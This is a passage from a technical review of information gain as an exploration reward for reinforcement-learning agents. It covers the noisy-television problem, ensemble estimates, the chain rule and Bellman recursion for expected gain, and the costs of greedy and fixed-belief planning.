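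Hou and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that include Gaussian noise, their reward is at least a constant multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem does not guarantee that a transition with a larger reward has a larger gain.

### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error will stop in front of a television showing random static in a maze, because it can never predict the next image. This is the noisy-television problem, and Door 2 is an example with only two pictures. Hou and colleagues credit the name to a 2018 paper by Burda and colleagues, and note that Schmidhuber had recognised the difficulty by 1991. They also distinguish a screen that is always on from one that the agent switches on with an action, which is worse if the agent learns to take that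 action.

Exact information gain does not reward noise, because it subtracts the uncertainty that noise causes. Once all the candidates with appreciable weight agree on how often each picture appears, seeing another picture cannot change the belief much, however improbable it was.

Even an immune agent first has to learn that the pictures are random, and how long this takes depends on its prior. Suppose the television shows a million different pictures, all equally often, and the agent begins with a Dirichlet count of 1 for each. The first look has an expected gain of 0.61 bits. After a million looks the expected gain is still about 0.32 bits, more than the agent expects from a first visit to door 3. Under its prior, the agent is still learning how often each picture appears. If the prior gave substantial probability to all pictures being equally likely, the expected gain would fall far sooner.

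Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, used a similar trap to find out what people seek. Their environment had 61 states, 50 of them in a random region. An action led to one of the 50 by chance, and further actions led to others. They recruited 63 people, who had to find a goal five times, and analysed data from 57. Participants who first found a goal worth 2 Swiss francs, and knew that goals worth 3 and 4 existed, kept exploring the random region, with no sign of a decline over the last four rounds. Simulated agents seeking information gain came to explore it less, while a fitted novelty-seeking model reproduced the main patterns in people's behaviour. The participants could mostly reconstruct the route to the goal afterwards, so a failure to learn the layout does not easily explain their persistence.

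### How approximations lose the immunity

The subtraction works only if the agent can distinguish noise from its own ignorance, and some approximations do not make this distinction. Mantiuk and colleagues also tested Dreamer, an agent that learns a compressed internal state from images. Its information-gain reward was the KL divergence between the internal state inferred after seeing the new image and the one predicted beforehand. This measures what the image reveals about the current state, not about the transition function. At door 2, an agent that predicts even odds and then sees the colour gets 1 bit on every visit, so the reward is equivalent to surprisal.

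Ensembles are meant to separate learnable uncertainty from noise, but until they have enough data, their models can disagree about pure noise, as in the trap that Shyam and colleagues added to their chain environment. Caron and colleagues found that this disagreement fades. In Mountain Car under a random policy, their ensemble's estimated information gain fell towards zero with or without varying noise, while prediction error and entropy levelled off at higher values.

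The delay can be harmful when the agent chooses where to go. Hou and colleagues gave Mountain Car an extra action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. They divided the state space into 100 cells and measured the share each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Reward for exploring | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
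| Disagreement in an ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance in time from states already seen in the episode | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network's output | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error in features relevant to the agent's actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Adding noise cut disagreement's coverage by a third and learning progress's by only an eighth. But learning progress had lower coverage without noise, and its lead with noise is small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 14.6 points). The prediction-error method in the last row filters out whatever the agent cannot influence, which probably failed here because the agent's own action produced the noise.

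More data does not always make an ensemble reliable. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with an example that amounts to doors 1 and 2. All the training data come from a place where outcomes are coin flips, but the task is to predict the outcome at another place, where one observation would reveal a hidden bit. However much the agent sees of door 2, it still has 1 bit to learn at door 1. Suppose that designers train several networks on many such halls, in half of which door 1 leads to the blue room. Every network learns to assign a probability of one half to an untried door 1 leading there. Their disagreement is therefore zero, and door 1 looks like noise. In Young's experiments, the ensemble's estimate fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value stayed constant.

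Young also analyses networks that fit a fixed data set exactly. Their disagreement about a new input depends on how large the designer made their random starting weights, and it can be far above or far below the truth.

In two studies of learned world models, which predict the consequences of actions, disagreement was a weaker guide to model error away from familiar data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement tracked prediction error fairly well when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, with a rank correlation of 0.678, but under random actions the correlation was 0.027. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports that unfamiliar actions multiplied the physical error by 2.6 within ten steps, but disagreement by only 1.2. This matters because an exploring agent relies on disagreement to find places where its model is wrong. Neither result directly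 measures how much information gain is lost, since prediction error is not the same as information gain.

### Which objective collects the best data

Small environments allow a comparison without these approximations of the belief. Gruaz and colleagues generated many environments that varied in their number of states, connections and amount of noise, and let agents keep simple counts of the transitions. Each agent pursued one of six rewards, including novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment. With few exceptions, information gain was best for discovering all the states and for learning accurate transition probabilities. Novelty was best for visiting the states evenly. A combination of the two came close to the best score on all three measures. The ranking of the rewards depended strongly on the environment.

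Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) made the comparison at a larger scale in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. They built 24 objectives into the Dreamer framework: nine based on prediction or uncertainty, which they call curiosity, four on the entropy of visited states, and eleven on control or distinguishable skills. Each agent explored using only its own objective, and the researchers trained a world model on the resulting data. They then used that model to learn tasks, so differences in task scores reflected the data each agent had collected. The environments included 25 simulated movement tasks, a robot kitchen and Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools.

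In one test, Keller and colleagues gave each pretrained model limited practice on a new task. They compared its score with that of an agent that started from scratch, and expressed the difference as a percentage of the score after full training on the task. They averaged this percentage over nine settings: a simulated walker with body sensors, the same walker with a camera, and Craftax, each with three kinds of world model.

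| Objective | What it rewards | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | Distance from states already visited | +25.8% |
| Never Give Up | Novelty within the episode, multiplied by lifetime novelty | +23.8% |
| Random network distillation | Error in predicting a fixed random network's output | +20.1% |
| Disagreement | Variance among five models' predictions | +19.8% |
| MAX, the method of Shyam and colleagues | Jensen-Rényi divergence among models | +18.0% |
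| Vanilla curiosity | Prediction error | +17.7% |
| CIG, the method of Joseph and colleagues | Disagreement not already accounted for by earlier steps | +10.7% |
| C-TeC, the method of Mohamed and colleagues | Unpredictability of later states | +0.8% |

The three estimates of information gain did well, but plain prediction error nearly matched the best of them and beat the most elaborate. One likely reason is that simulated physics has little noise, so surprise and information gain are nearly the same. Keller and colleagues used standard environments and did not add a noisy television to them. They also adapted every method to their own framework. MAX, for instance, had five small networks, whereas Shyam and colleagues had used 32 for their robots. Keller and colleagues caution that, given such differences, the results can't be attributed to an objective's complexity alone.

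Curiosity had the best overall ranking of the three families, but this doesn't show that information gain is the best objective, because the family also includes Never Give Up and random network distillation, which measure novelty. In Craftax, an agent pretrained with Never Give Up scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice. An agent starting from scratch scored 5.9 after the same practice and needed about 3.1 million steps to match the pretrained agent. However, the pretrained agent had already explored for 5 million steps, so pretraining is worthwhile only if exploration takes few resources or the model is used for several tasks.

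Some agents have no model from which to compute information gain. According to Hou and colleagues, maintaining a posterior with Gaussian processes or Bayesian neural networks takes a lot of computation and is hard to scale to images. Mohamed and colleagues avoid both the posterior and the world model. Their method, C-TeC, learns only which states tend to follow which actions, and rewards actions whose later consequences are hard to predict from what it has learned. A noisy television did not reduce its performance, because random static does not help the network identify which states occur close together in time. C-TeC's low average in the comparison by Keller and colleagues comes from a version attached to a world model, a setting it was not designed for.

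## How the bits of a trajectory divide among its steps

An exploring agent usually makes many transitions, and some of them matter only because of where they lead. Its objective should therefore cover the whole trajectory. Let b₀ be the agent's belief at the start and b_T its belief after T steps. The utility of an exploration policy π is the information gain the agent expects from the trajectory that π produces:

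U(π) = E[KL(b_T ‖ b₀)]

The average is over all trajectories possible under π, weighted by the agent's own predictions. Shyam and colleagues use the same name for their objective, but they score every transition in a plan against the agent's belief at the time of planning.

The definition uses only the first and last beliefs. To choose actions one at a time, the agent also needs to know how many bits each step contributes.

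### The chain rule

Bayes' rule works on a whole trajectory τ as it does on one transition:

b_T(θ) / b₀(θ) = p(τ | θ, π) / p(τ | π)

Both probabilities on the right, the candidate's and the agent's average, are products, with one factor for each action and one for each next state. The action factors are the same in both, because the policy can depend on what the agent has seen but not on θ itself, so they cancel. Let hₜ be the history, everything the agent has done and seen up to its arrival in sₜ. Taking logarithms turns what is left into a sum:

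log₂ [b_T(θ) / b₀(θ)] = Σₜ log₂ [p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ) / p(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)]

Each term has the same form as for a single transition, with the current belief bₜ in place of b₀, so its average is the expected gain of that transition computed from bₜ. Hence

U(π) = E[EIG(s₀, a₀; b₀) + EIG(s₁, a₁; b₁) + … + EIG(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁; b_T₋₁)]

where the last argument is the belief the agent holds when it acts. This is the chain rule for mutual information. It credits each step only with what the earlier steps have left unlearned. Two visits to door 3 therefore have an expected gain of 0.279 + 0.197 = 0.476 bits, and not twice 0.279.

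Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) prove the rule in *Deep Adaptive Design* for sequences of experiments in which a deterministic policy uses the results so far to pick each experiment. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (2022) extends the result to stochastic policies and shows that, for these policies, the total is the mutual information between the unknown and the full record of choices and outcomes.

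### Why the gains add up on average

Sun and colleagues reach the same result by following the beliefs directly, and their proof also shows what goes wrong along a single path. Take two steps, with beliefs b₀, b₁ and b₂. The divergence of the last belief from the first splits into two sums:

KL(b₂ ‖ b₀) = Σ b₂(θ) log₂ [b₂(θ) / b₁(θ)] + Σ b₂(θ) log₂ [b₁(θ) / b₀(θ)]

The first sum is the gain of the second step. The second sum resembles the gain of the first step, except that its weights come from b₂ instead of b₁.

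Bayes' rule removes the mismatch on average. Suppose the agent has made the first step and not yet the second. For each next state s′, the rule gives p(s′) b₂(θ) = b₁(θ) p(s′ | θ). Summing over s′ gives

Σ p(s′) b₂(θ) = b₁(θ) Σ p(s′ | θ) = b₁(θ)

The agent's future belief, averaged over the outcomes it predicts, is its present belief. If it expected to become more confident in some candidate, it should be more confident already. With b₁ in place of b₂, the second sum becomes the gain of the first step, and so

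E[KL(b₂ ‖ b₀)] = KL(b₁ ‖ b₀) + E[KL(b₂ ‖ b₁)]

The same argument, applied repeatedly, covers trajectories of any length.

Sun and colleagues warn that under other measures of learning, the gains from each step may not add up to the gain from the whole trajectory. Even reversing the order of the two beliefs in the divergence makes the totals differ. With the old belief first, the gains from two visits to door 3 would sum to 0.727 bits on average, while the divergence over the whole trip would average 0.967 bits.

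### Blue, then red

Along an actual path the gains do not add up. These are the possible results of two visits to door 3, in bits:

| Rooms seen | Probability | Gain, first visit | Gain, second visit | Sum of gains | Divergence of final belief from prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the same colour | ⅔ | 0.279 | 0.104 | 0.383 | 0.623 |
| One of each | ⅓ | 0.279 | 0.383 | 0.661 | 0.180 |
| Average | | 0.279 | 0.197 | 0.476 | 0.476 |

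After a blue room and then a red one, the agent's belief mildly favours values of q near one half. The sum of gains counts both changes of belief in full, although the second partly reversed the first. The final belief is 0.180 bits from the prior, down from 0.279 bits after one visit.

The discrepancy is in the second sum of the two-sum formula. After blue and red, this sum is −0.202 bits, because the final belief puts much of its weight on low values of q, which the blue room had made less likely. After two blue rooms, it is 0.519 bits. After a first blue room, the agent gives these two outcomes probabilities of one third and two thirds, so the second sum averages 0.279 bits, which is the gain of the first visit.

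Sun and colleagues show the same effect at a larger scale. They drew 1,000 samples from a distribution over three outcomes with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and used them to update a Dirichlet prior with a count of 50/3 for each outcome. The sum of the one-step gains could not fall, because a divergence is never negative. The divergence from the prior rose and fell, and the gap between the two became large.

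Information gain thus differs from ordinary non-negative rewards, which never reduce the total an agent has collected. The sum of two realised information gains is not the distance between any two of the agent's beliefs, so a log of past gains is a poor record of how far its belief has moved. Sun and colleagues conclude that an agent may treat the gains as additive rewards only when planning ahead.

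The fall in entropy at a single step can be negative, but the falls along any path add up to the total fall because the intermediate entropies cancel. On the blue-then-red path, entropy falls by 0.279 bits and then rises by 0.098, for a total fall of 0.180 up to rounding. Bezzi (2018), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, compares four measures of the information in a single outcome and finds that none keeps all the properties of mutual information. According to *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), the fall in entropy is the only such measure that is additive, and the divergence is the only one that is never negative. An agent that plans ahead can use either of these two, because their averages are equal.

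### The recursion for the best policy

What the agent has already learned is fixed. Sun and colleagues use this to show that the policy with the highest expected future information gain, measured from the agent's current belief, also has the highest expected total gain, measured from the original prior. The agent can therefore discard the prior and plan from its current belief.

Let V_k(s, b) be the most information the agent can expect to gain in k more steps, starting in state s with belief b. With no steps left, V₀ = 0. Otherwise

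V_k(s, b) = maxₐ [EIG(s, a; b) + Σ p(s′ | s, a; b) V_k₋₁(s′, b′)]

where b′ is the belief after the agent sees s′. The first term is the immediate expected gain, and the second is the expected value of the state and belief that the agent will reach. Sun and colleagues call V the curiosity value. The equation is the Bellman equation of a Bayes-adaptive MDP with information gain in place of task reward.

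The proof that this policy is optimal is by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, the best action is the one with the highest expected gain. If V_k₋₁ is the best that any policy can do in k − 1 steps, then the best policy for k steps is to take the action that maximises the bracketed expression and continue optimally.

### When greedy choice fails

A greedy agent drops the second term and always takes the action with the highest immediate expected gain. This works in the hall with four doors because every trip takes two steps and ends where it began, so no choice affects what the agent can try later.

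Suppose there is also a fifth door, which opens onto a passage the agent already knows. Two steps along the passage is a second hall with ten doors, each like door 1. With twelve steps, the greedy agent goes through door 1 once and then through door 3 five times, for a total expected gain of 1.86 bits. It never enters the passage, however many steps it has, because the passage has an immediate gain of zero, while the expected gain at door 3 shrinks but stays positive. The recursion adds the value of the second hall to the passage's immediate gain and finds a plan worth 5 bits, one for each of five new doors.

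The best action also depends on how many steps remain. If the agent has tried only door 1 and has four steps left, the passage is worth 1 bit, compared with 0.476 bits for two visits to door 3. With two steps left, the passage is worth 0 bits.

Greedy choice can go wrong even when the agent doesn't have to travel, often because the objective covers less than the full transition function. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) reports that a greedy policy can perform arbitrarily badly when tests are complementary, meaning that a set of them yields far more than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose the agent wants to know only whether two doors like door 1 lead to the same colour. Seeing behind one door gives no information about the match, but seeing behind both settles the question. A greedy agent that counts bits about the match therefore has no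 reason to open either door, while one that counts bits about the whole transition function gains 1 bit at each.

This kind of complementarity cannot arise when an agent is learning a whole MDP, because next states are independent of one another once the transition function is known. The expected gain from any two observations fixed in advance is therefore at most the sum of their separate expected gains. But a particular outcome can still make the next observation more informative. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that a door always leads to the red room, and gives the other 1 per cent to the possibility that the door is like door 3. The first visit has an expected gain of 0.038 bits. A second visit has an expected gain of 0.197 bits if the first led to the blue room, and 0.014 bits if it led to the red room.

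Theoretical guarantees for greedy choice therefore hold only under certain conditions. *Sequential Information Maximization* (Chen, Hassani and colleagues, 2015) guarantees that greedy choice comes close to the optimum with noisy observations, depending on how well the learner can separate outcomes despite the noise. It also gives examples in which separability is too low and the greedy policy fails to select informative tests. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) finds that greedy choice performs poorly under noise when the learner needs only to identify which class of hypotheses is correct.

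### Why the policy needs the belief

In the hall, a policy that depends only on the current state must choose among the doors with the same probabilities on both trips. If it always picks door 1, two trips yield 1 bit. If it chooses at random between doors 1 and 3, it does best by taking door 1 about three times in four, for an expected 1.07 bits. An agent that takes its belief into account goes through door 1 and then door 3, for an expected 1.279 bits.

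A related shortcut failed in an experiment by Sun and colleagues. Their MDP had two densely connected groups of five states, joined by a corridor of fifty. The agent moved predictably along the corridor, but inside the groups it had to learn randomly chosen transition probabilities. One agent used Q-learning, which stores a single value for each state and action, with the realised information gain as its reward. It got stuck in the group where it started. After a few attempts it had nothing left to learn about the first step into the corridor, so the stored value of that step fell below the value of moving around inside the group. The stored values did not account for the unexplored second group. Over the same 4,000 steps, a greedy agent that computed expected gains from its belief travelled back and forth between the groups. Greedy choice can thus work well when there are unfamiliar transitions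 along the route.

A fixed schedule, such as door 1 first and door 3 second, needs neither state nor belief. Statisticians call this batch design. It can take account of how the experiments overlap, but it cannot respond to their results. Foster and colleagues illustrate greedy choice with the task of cutting a line at two points into pieces as equal as possible. Greedy choice cuts at one half and then at one quarter or three quarters, while the best cuts are at one third and two thirds. Suppose a number is hidden somewhere on the line, and each cut is a question, answered truthfully, about whether the number lies to the left or the right. If the learner must ask both questions before hearing an answer, the greedy cuts give 1.5 bits and the best ones 1.58. If it hears the first answer before asking the second question, it can halve the remaining interval each time and gain 2 bits. In this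 example, feedback adds 0.5 bits to the greedy result, while planning both cuts together adds only 0.08.

Shen and Huan (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, show that the best adaptive policy can never do worse than batch or greedy design, because both are special cases of adaptive policies. A batch design is an adaptive policy that ignores the results, and a greedy design is one that optimises only the next step.

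### The cost of exact planning

To compute V_k exactly, the agent has to consider every possible sequence of k actions and resulting states. With A actions and S possible next states, Sun and colleagues give the amount of computation as proportional to (S × A)ᵏ. In the hall, each trip has eight possible results, one for each door and colour, so a plan for ten trips covers 8¹⁰ histories, more than a billion. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (Huan and Marzouk, 2016) describes the same exponential growth for sequences of laboratory or field experiments, where the results may also be continuous.

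Some of these histories lead to the same belief, because a Dirichlet belief depends on how often each transition occurred and not on the order. Ten trips can produce at most 19,448 different sets of counts, so merging equivalent histories makes the hall manageable. Merging is not enough for larger environments. In an MDP with 60 states and two actions, a single set can contain 7,200 counts.

One way to reduce the computation needed at each step is to do most of it beforehand. Foster and colleagues train a neural network that takes the history as input and outputs the next experiment in milliseconds. Because the total information gain equals the sum of the gains at each step, they can train the network on the total without computing a belief or an expected gain at the intermediate steps. In each training simulation, the computer draws a value of θ, generates a history from it, and compares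 the probability of that history under the true θ with its average probability under the true θ and L others. The resulting estimate of the total is too low on average and cannot exceed log₂(L + 1) bits, so measuring a total of 10 bits takes at least 1,023 alternative values of θ.

Shen and Huan also train a policy on simulated runs, but they reward it once, at the end, with the divergence of the final belief from the prior. This gives the same expected total as a reward after every experiment, by their version of the additivity theorem, but takes only one Bayesian update per run. They tested the method on a two-experiment problem with a known solution, where the objective was the information gain minus a penalty that depended on the final variance. The learned policy scored 0.775 on average, against an exact optimum of about 0.783. This agreement is reassuring for small problems, but nobody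 has an exact answer to compare with for long horizons.

### Long and endless horizons

The bits available from a door depend on how long the agent can keep visiting it. Door 1 yields 1 bit in total, on the first visit. Door 3 never runs out:

| Visits to door 3 | Total expected gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | 1.23 bits |
| 100 | 2.74 bits |
| 1,000 | 4.38 bits |

The expected gain of a visit approaches 1/(2n) nats, where n is the total count, so the gains over T visits add up to roughly ½ ln T nats. Each doubling of the number of visits therefore eventually adds half a bit. Sun and colleagues use a coin of unknown bias, the same problem as door 3, to illustrate that the total grows like log T without limit.

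If an agent has no fixed lifespan, this growth means we cannot rank policies by their totals. Any policy that returns to door 3 infinitely often has an infinite total, even if it does so only once in a thousand trips and never tries door 1.

The usual remedy is a discount factor γ below 1, as with task reward. The recursion becomes

V(s, b) = maxₐ [EIG(s, a; b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a; b) V(s′, b′)]

Sun and colleagues show that if 1 − γ is treated as the probability that the interaction ends after each step, the discounted value of a fixed policy is the information the agent expects to have gained by the end. This value is an average of the undiscounted totals for every possible number of steps k, weighted by (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹. If an agent visits door 3 repeatedly, with a discount of 0.99 per visit, the discounted total is about 2.4 bits.

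For finite MDPs with Dirichlet beliefs, Sun and colleagues prove that the discounted value is always finite. The proof uses the fact that next states are independent given the transition function. Averaged over what the agent might see in the meantime, the expected gain from a later transition from a given state and action is never greater than the gain expected from the first. If g is the largest expected gain of any single transition under the current belief, the discounted total is therefore at most g/(1 − γ). By the same argument, an agent that plans only k steps ahead loses at most γᵏg/(1 − γ) by ignoring later steps. With γ = 0.9 and g = 1 bit, all steps after the fiftieth together add at most about 0.05 bits.

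Discounting does not keep the total expected information gain finite in every environment. Sun and colleagues give a counterexample with an infinite list of slot machines. Machine n has n possible outcomes, each with a Dirichlet count of 1/n, and the expected gain from its first use grows like log n. At time t, the agent may use only the first exp(exp(t²)) machines (about 5 × 10²³ at t = 2), so its options are always finite. But the largest available gain grows like exp(t²), while the discount factor shrinks only like γᵗ. Their product therefore grows without limit for every positive γ, and so does the discounted value. This cannot happen in a finite MDP, but the example shows that a discounted total in bits is meaningful only if the available information gain cannot grow faster than the discount shrinks it.

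## Planning as if the belief did not change

Exact planning takes a lot of computation because every imagined transition changes the belief, and the planner has to track every belief that could result. Most workable methods instead score each step of a planned trajectory against the agent's current belief, as if the agent would learn nothing from the earlier steps. This fixed-belief scoring turns exploration into an ordinary planning problem, but it can count the same information more than once.

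### The exploration MDP

Shyam and colleagues start from the average gain of the transitions that a policy π would bring about:

IG(π) = Σ p(s, a, s′ | π) IG(s, a, s′)

They split the probability of a transition into the probability that the policy visits s and takes a, and the predicted probability of s′. Summing over s′ then turns the realised gains into expected gains. Which pairs the policy visits depends on how the environment behaves, so they also average over the candidate transition functions:

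IG(π) = Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_s,a p(s, a | π, θ) EIG(s, a; b)

The formula calculates every gain from the same belief b. The derivation also uses b to predict s′, which assumes that the agent learned nothing on its way to s. After one trip through door 1, the agent knows which room comes next, but the formula still gives the two rooms even odds on the second trip.

Shyam and colleagues then define an "exploration MDP", which exists only inside the agent's planner. It has the same states and actions as the real environment and starts in the agent's current state. Its reward is EIG(s, a; b), and its transition function is the agent's average prediction p(s′ | s, a; b). The recursion for the best policy keeps b where the exact version has the updated belief b′:

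Ṽ_k(s) = maxₐ [EIG(s, a; b) + Σ p(s′ | s, a; b) Ṽ_k₋₁(s′)]

The planner now needs only one value for each state and number of remaining steps. Ten trips in the hall take 20 steps, so it evaluates 3 × 4 × 20 = 240 combinations of state, action and time. An exact planner that does not merge histories would evaluate more than a billion of them.

Using the average prediction is a simplification too, because it amounts to drawing a new candidate from the belief at every transition. An agent that knows door 1 always leads to the same room assigns probability ½ to finding the blue room on both of two trips, but in the exploration MDP that probability is ¼.

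The agent builds the exploration MDP from its current ensemble of models, finds a good policy for it, and takes an action in the real environment. It then adds the observed transition to its data and retrains the models, which supply the belief for the next plan. To save computation, it can take several actions before retraining and replanning.

### Information counted twice

Suppose the agent in the hall is planning two trips. These are its scores, in bits:

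| Plan | Fixed-belief score | True expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 twice | 2 | 1 |
| Door 1, then door 3 | 1.279 | 1.279 |
| Door 3 twice | 0.557 | 0.476 |
| Door 2 twice | 0 | 0 |

The agent prefers to go through door 1 twice, although it would learn nothing on the second trip. Shyam and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own derivation, which ignores how observing some of the planned transitions and retraining the models would change the value of the rest. In a chain of states, their agent planned to loop between pairs of uncertain states instead of visiting many different states.

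For a fixed sequence of doors, the excess is the total correlation of the outcomes, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. For two trips through door 1, each outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, but their joint entropy is also 1 bit, so the excess is 1 bit. At door 3, it is 1 + 1 − 1.918 = 0.082 bits. At door 2, the outcomes are independent, so the excess is zero.

*Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference* (2026) proves the same relationship for a team of robots with a shared belief. If each robot scores its own plan separately, several may plan to gather the same information. The paper proposes that the robots commit to plans in a fixed order, with each robot credited only for the information it is expected to add to the earlier robots' expected observations. These conditional gains add up to the team's joint gain.

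Fixed-belief scoring can also undervalue exploration, because it ignores how learning on one trip helps the agent choose a door on the next. Suppose the blue room holds many sealed boxes, each containing one of 32 equally likely objects, and the agent may open one box per visit for a gain of 5 bits. Under fixed-belief scoring, the best plan is to use door 1 on both trips, for a score of 2 × (1 + ½ × 5) = 7 bits. But an agent that updates its belief will know after one trip whether door 1 leads to the boxes. If it does, the agent goes back for another 5 bits, and if not, it tries door 3. Its true expected gain is 7.39 bits.

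Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues warn in *Active Learning of MDP Models* that planning as if the belief did not change gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the value of exact planning. They solve the exploration MDP for the current average model, using one of several measures of learning as the reward.

### What replanning repairs

In the hall with four doors, the mistaken plan does no harm because the agent replans before its second trip. It intends to use door 1 twice, but after the first trip it updates its belief and door 1 scores zero, so it goes through door 3 instead. It still gets the full expected gain of 1.279 bits.

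Replanning cannot help if the first action rules out the better alternative. Suppose the agent must choose between two one-way passages and will then have time for five trips. The left passage leads to a hall with a single door like door 1, and the right one to a hall with five doors like door 3. Fixed-belief scoring gives the left passage 5 bits and the right passage 1.39 bits, but the true values are 1 bit and 1.39 bits. The agent therefore goes left, learns all it can there on its first trip, and cannot go back to take the right passage.

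Sun and colleagues prove that the error becomes small once the agent has enough data. Let q be the exact discounted value of an action and q̃ its value in the exploration MDP. For a finite MDP with Dirichlet beliefs,

|q − q̃| ≤ K / c²

Here c is the smallest total count of any state-action pair, including the counts from the prior, and K depends only on the number of states and the discount factor. The square appears because, when the counts are large, one more observation changes the expected gain of the observed pair by an amount of order 1/c². It also shifts the predicted probabilities by an amount of order 1/c, but the effect of this shift is proportional to the value of later steps, which is at most of order 1/c, so the effect is at most of order 1/c².

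Because the values shrink as well, the relative error is more informative. At door 3, fixed-belief scoring overstates the gain from two visits by 17 per cent at the start, but by only about half a per cent after 98 visits. Sun and colleagues prove that the ratio of q to q̃ approaches 1 if the agent follows the shortcut and can always get from any state to any other. If it cannot, it may be cut off from part of the environment, and then the smallest count stops growing and the bound stops improving.

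The guarantee is weakest early, when the agent has the most to learn. Until the agent has tried every action in every state, c is at most the prior count of an untried state-action pair. A prior like Beta(0.1, 0.1), under which a door nearly always leads to the same room, has c = 0.2 and a bound of 25K. Such doors resemble door 1, where counting the same gain twice does the most damage.

*Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023) defends this approach for continuous states by showing that, with Gaussian noise, the information gain of an episode is at most a sum of terms based on the current model's uncertainty at each step. An agent that maximises this sum therefore maximises an upper bound on its information gain. But a plan with a high upper bound may still yield little information. For example, 2 bits is a valid upper bound on the gain from two trips through door 1.

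### Planned and short-sighted exploration

Even with these errors, planning can be much better than choosing the largest immediate gain. Sun and colleagues tested the shortcut in their environment with two groups of five states joined by a corridor of fifty. The agent re-solved the exploration MDP at every step. In a typical run of 4,000 steps, it gained clearly more information than agents using greedy choice, Q-learning or random actions, especially early on. Random actions rarely took the agent across the corridor, since a random walk needs on the order of 50² = 2,500 steps to cover that distance. The result is only illustrative, because Sun and colleagues show a single run and had no exact optimum for comparison.

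Araya-López and colleagues ran 100 trials on a chain of five states, where one action moves the agent a step to the right and the other returns it to the start. In the standard version, the agent's action had the opposite effect one time in five. The greedy agent did very badly because reaching the far states requires looking ahead. Random actions did fairly well, but needed several hundred more steps to reach an equally good belief than the shortcut of planning as if the belief did not change. A reward of 1/n for a state-action pair with total count n worked about as well as the more elaborate measures of learning. In a bandit problem, where the agent can try any option at any time, the methods hardly differed.

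Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, examined which environments make planning worthwhile. They generated 200 environments of each of three types:

| Type | States and actions | How actions work |
|---|---|---|
| Dense Worlds | 10 states, 4 actions | Each action can lead to any state, with random probabilities |
| Mazes | 36 rooms, 4 actions | Noisy moves in four directions, with 30 transporters that lead to a single room |
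| 1-2-3 Worlds | 10 states, 3 actions | The actions have one, two and three equally likely destinations |

Little and Sommer's agents maximised predicted information gain, which measures changes in predictions, not in beliefs. They compared the greedy agent with one that could jump to any state before acting, to measure how much the need to move between states limited learning. They added up each agent's remaining model error over time. The greedy agent's total was 2 per cent higher in Dense Worlds, 127 per cent higher in 1-2-3 Worlds and 259 per cent higher in mazes.

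They then had the agent plan ten steps ahead, with a discount factor of 0.95 and scores fixed at their current values. Planning helped most in mazes and moderately in 1-2-3 Worlds. In Dense Worlds, even random actions came close to the best possible performance. Using the true transition function instead of the learned one for planning made a difference only in mazes, and that difference was small compared with the benefit of planning itself. Errors in the predicted route were therefore a minor problem in these environments.

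Little and Sommer note that planning of this kind assumes fixed rewards, whereas information gain shrinks as the agent learns. Discounting may partly compensate by lowering the value of later visits, but it lowers the value of a first visit to a distant place just as much. They suggest borrowing from the theory of animal foraging, in which an animal should leave a patch of food once its yield falls to the average elsewhere, after allowing for travel.

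Loxley and Sommer (2025), in *Learning controllable dynamics through informative exploration*, studied an environment with two states and two actions. In state one, action 1 moves the agent permanently to state two, while action 2 keeps it in state one. Their greedy agent took action 1 immediately and could learn nothing more about state one. Over 20 steps it learned less than an agent acting at random, which on average stayed in state one slightly longer.

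Loxley and Sommer's planning agent did better by updating its counts inside the simulation. For each possible action, it simulated the greedy policy to the end of the 20 steps, adding each simulated transition to the counts before scoring the next. Its plan therefore accounted for the fall in future gains. The agent took action 2 six times before leaving state one.

Fixed-belief scoring would not have produced this behaviour, even with replanning. At the start, all four state-action pairs have the same score, and a plan that ignores learning can collect that score at every step. Once the agent has tried action 2 in state one, that pair's score falls well below the others. The agent would therefore take action 1 by its second step at the latest.

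The extra observations helped when Loxley and Sommer used the learned models for a task in a 100-state version of the environment. In state one, action 1 carried a penalty of 2 and action 2 a penalty of 1, and there were no other penalties. The best policy was to take action 1 and leave state one after a single penalty of 2. The planning agent's model led to this policy. The models from the greedy agent, the random agent and an agent that could jump between states all led to action 2, because they wrongly implied that it could also reach state two. The agent then incurred a penalty of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100. However, the planning agent had an unusual advantage, because it drew its imagined transitions from a simulator of the true environment. An agent that has to rely on its own model may plan less well.

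### The chain and the ant maze

Shyam and colleagues tested fixed-belief planning with learned neural networks. Their first environment was a chain of 50 states, with two actions that moved the agent left or right. They swapped the effects of the actions at random in about half the states, so repeating one action would not lead to the far end. Each episode started in the second state and lasted 59 steps. After three random episodes, the agent used tree search to find a sequence of actions, took the first action, retrained its three networks and planned again.

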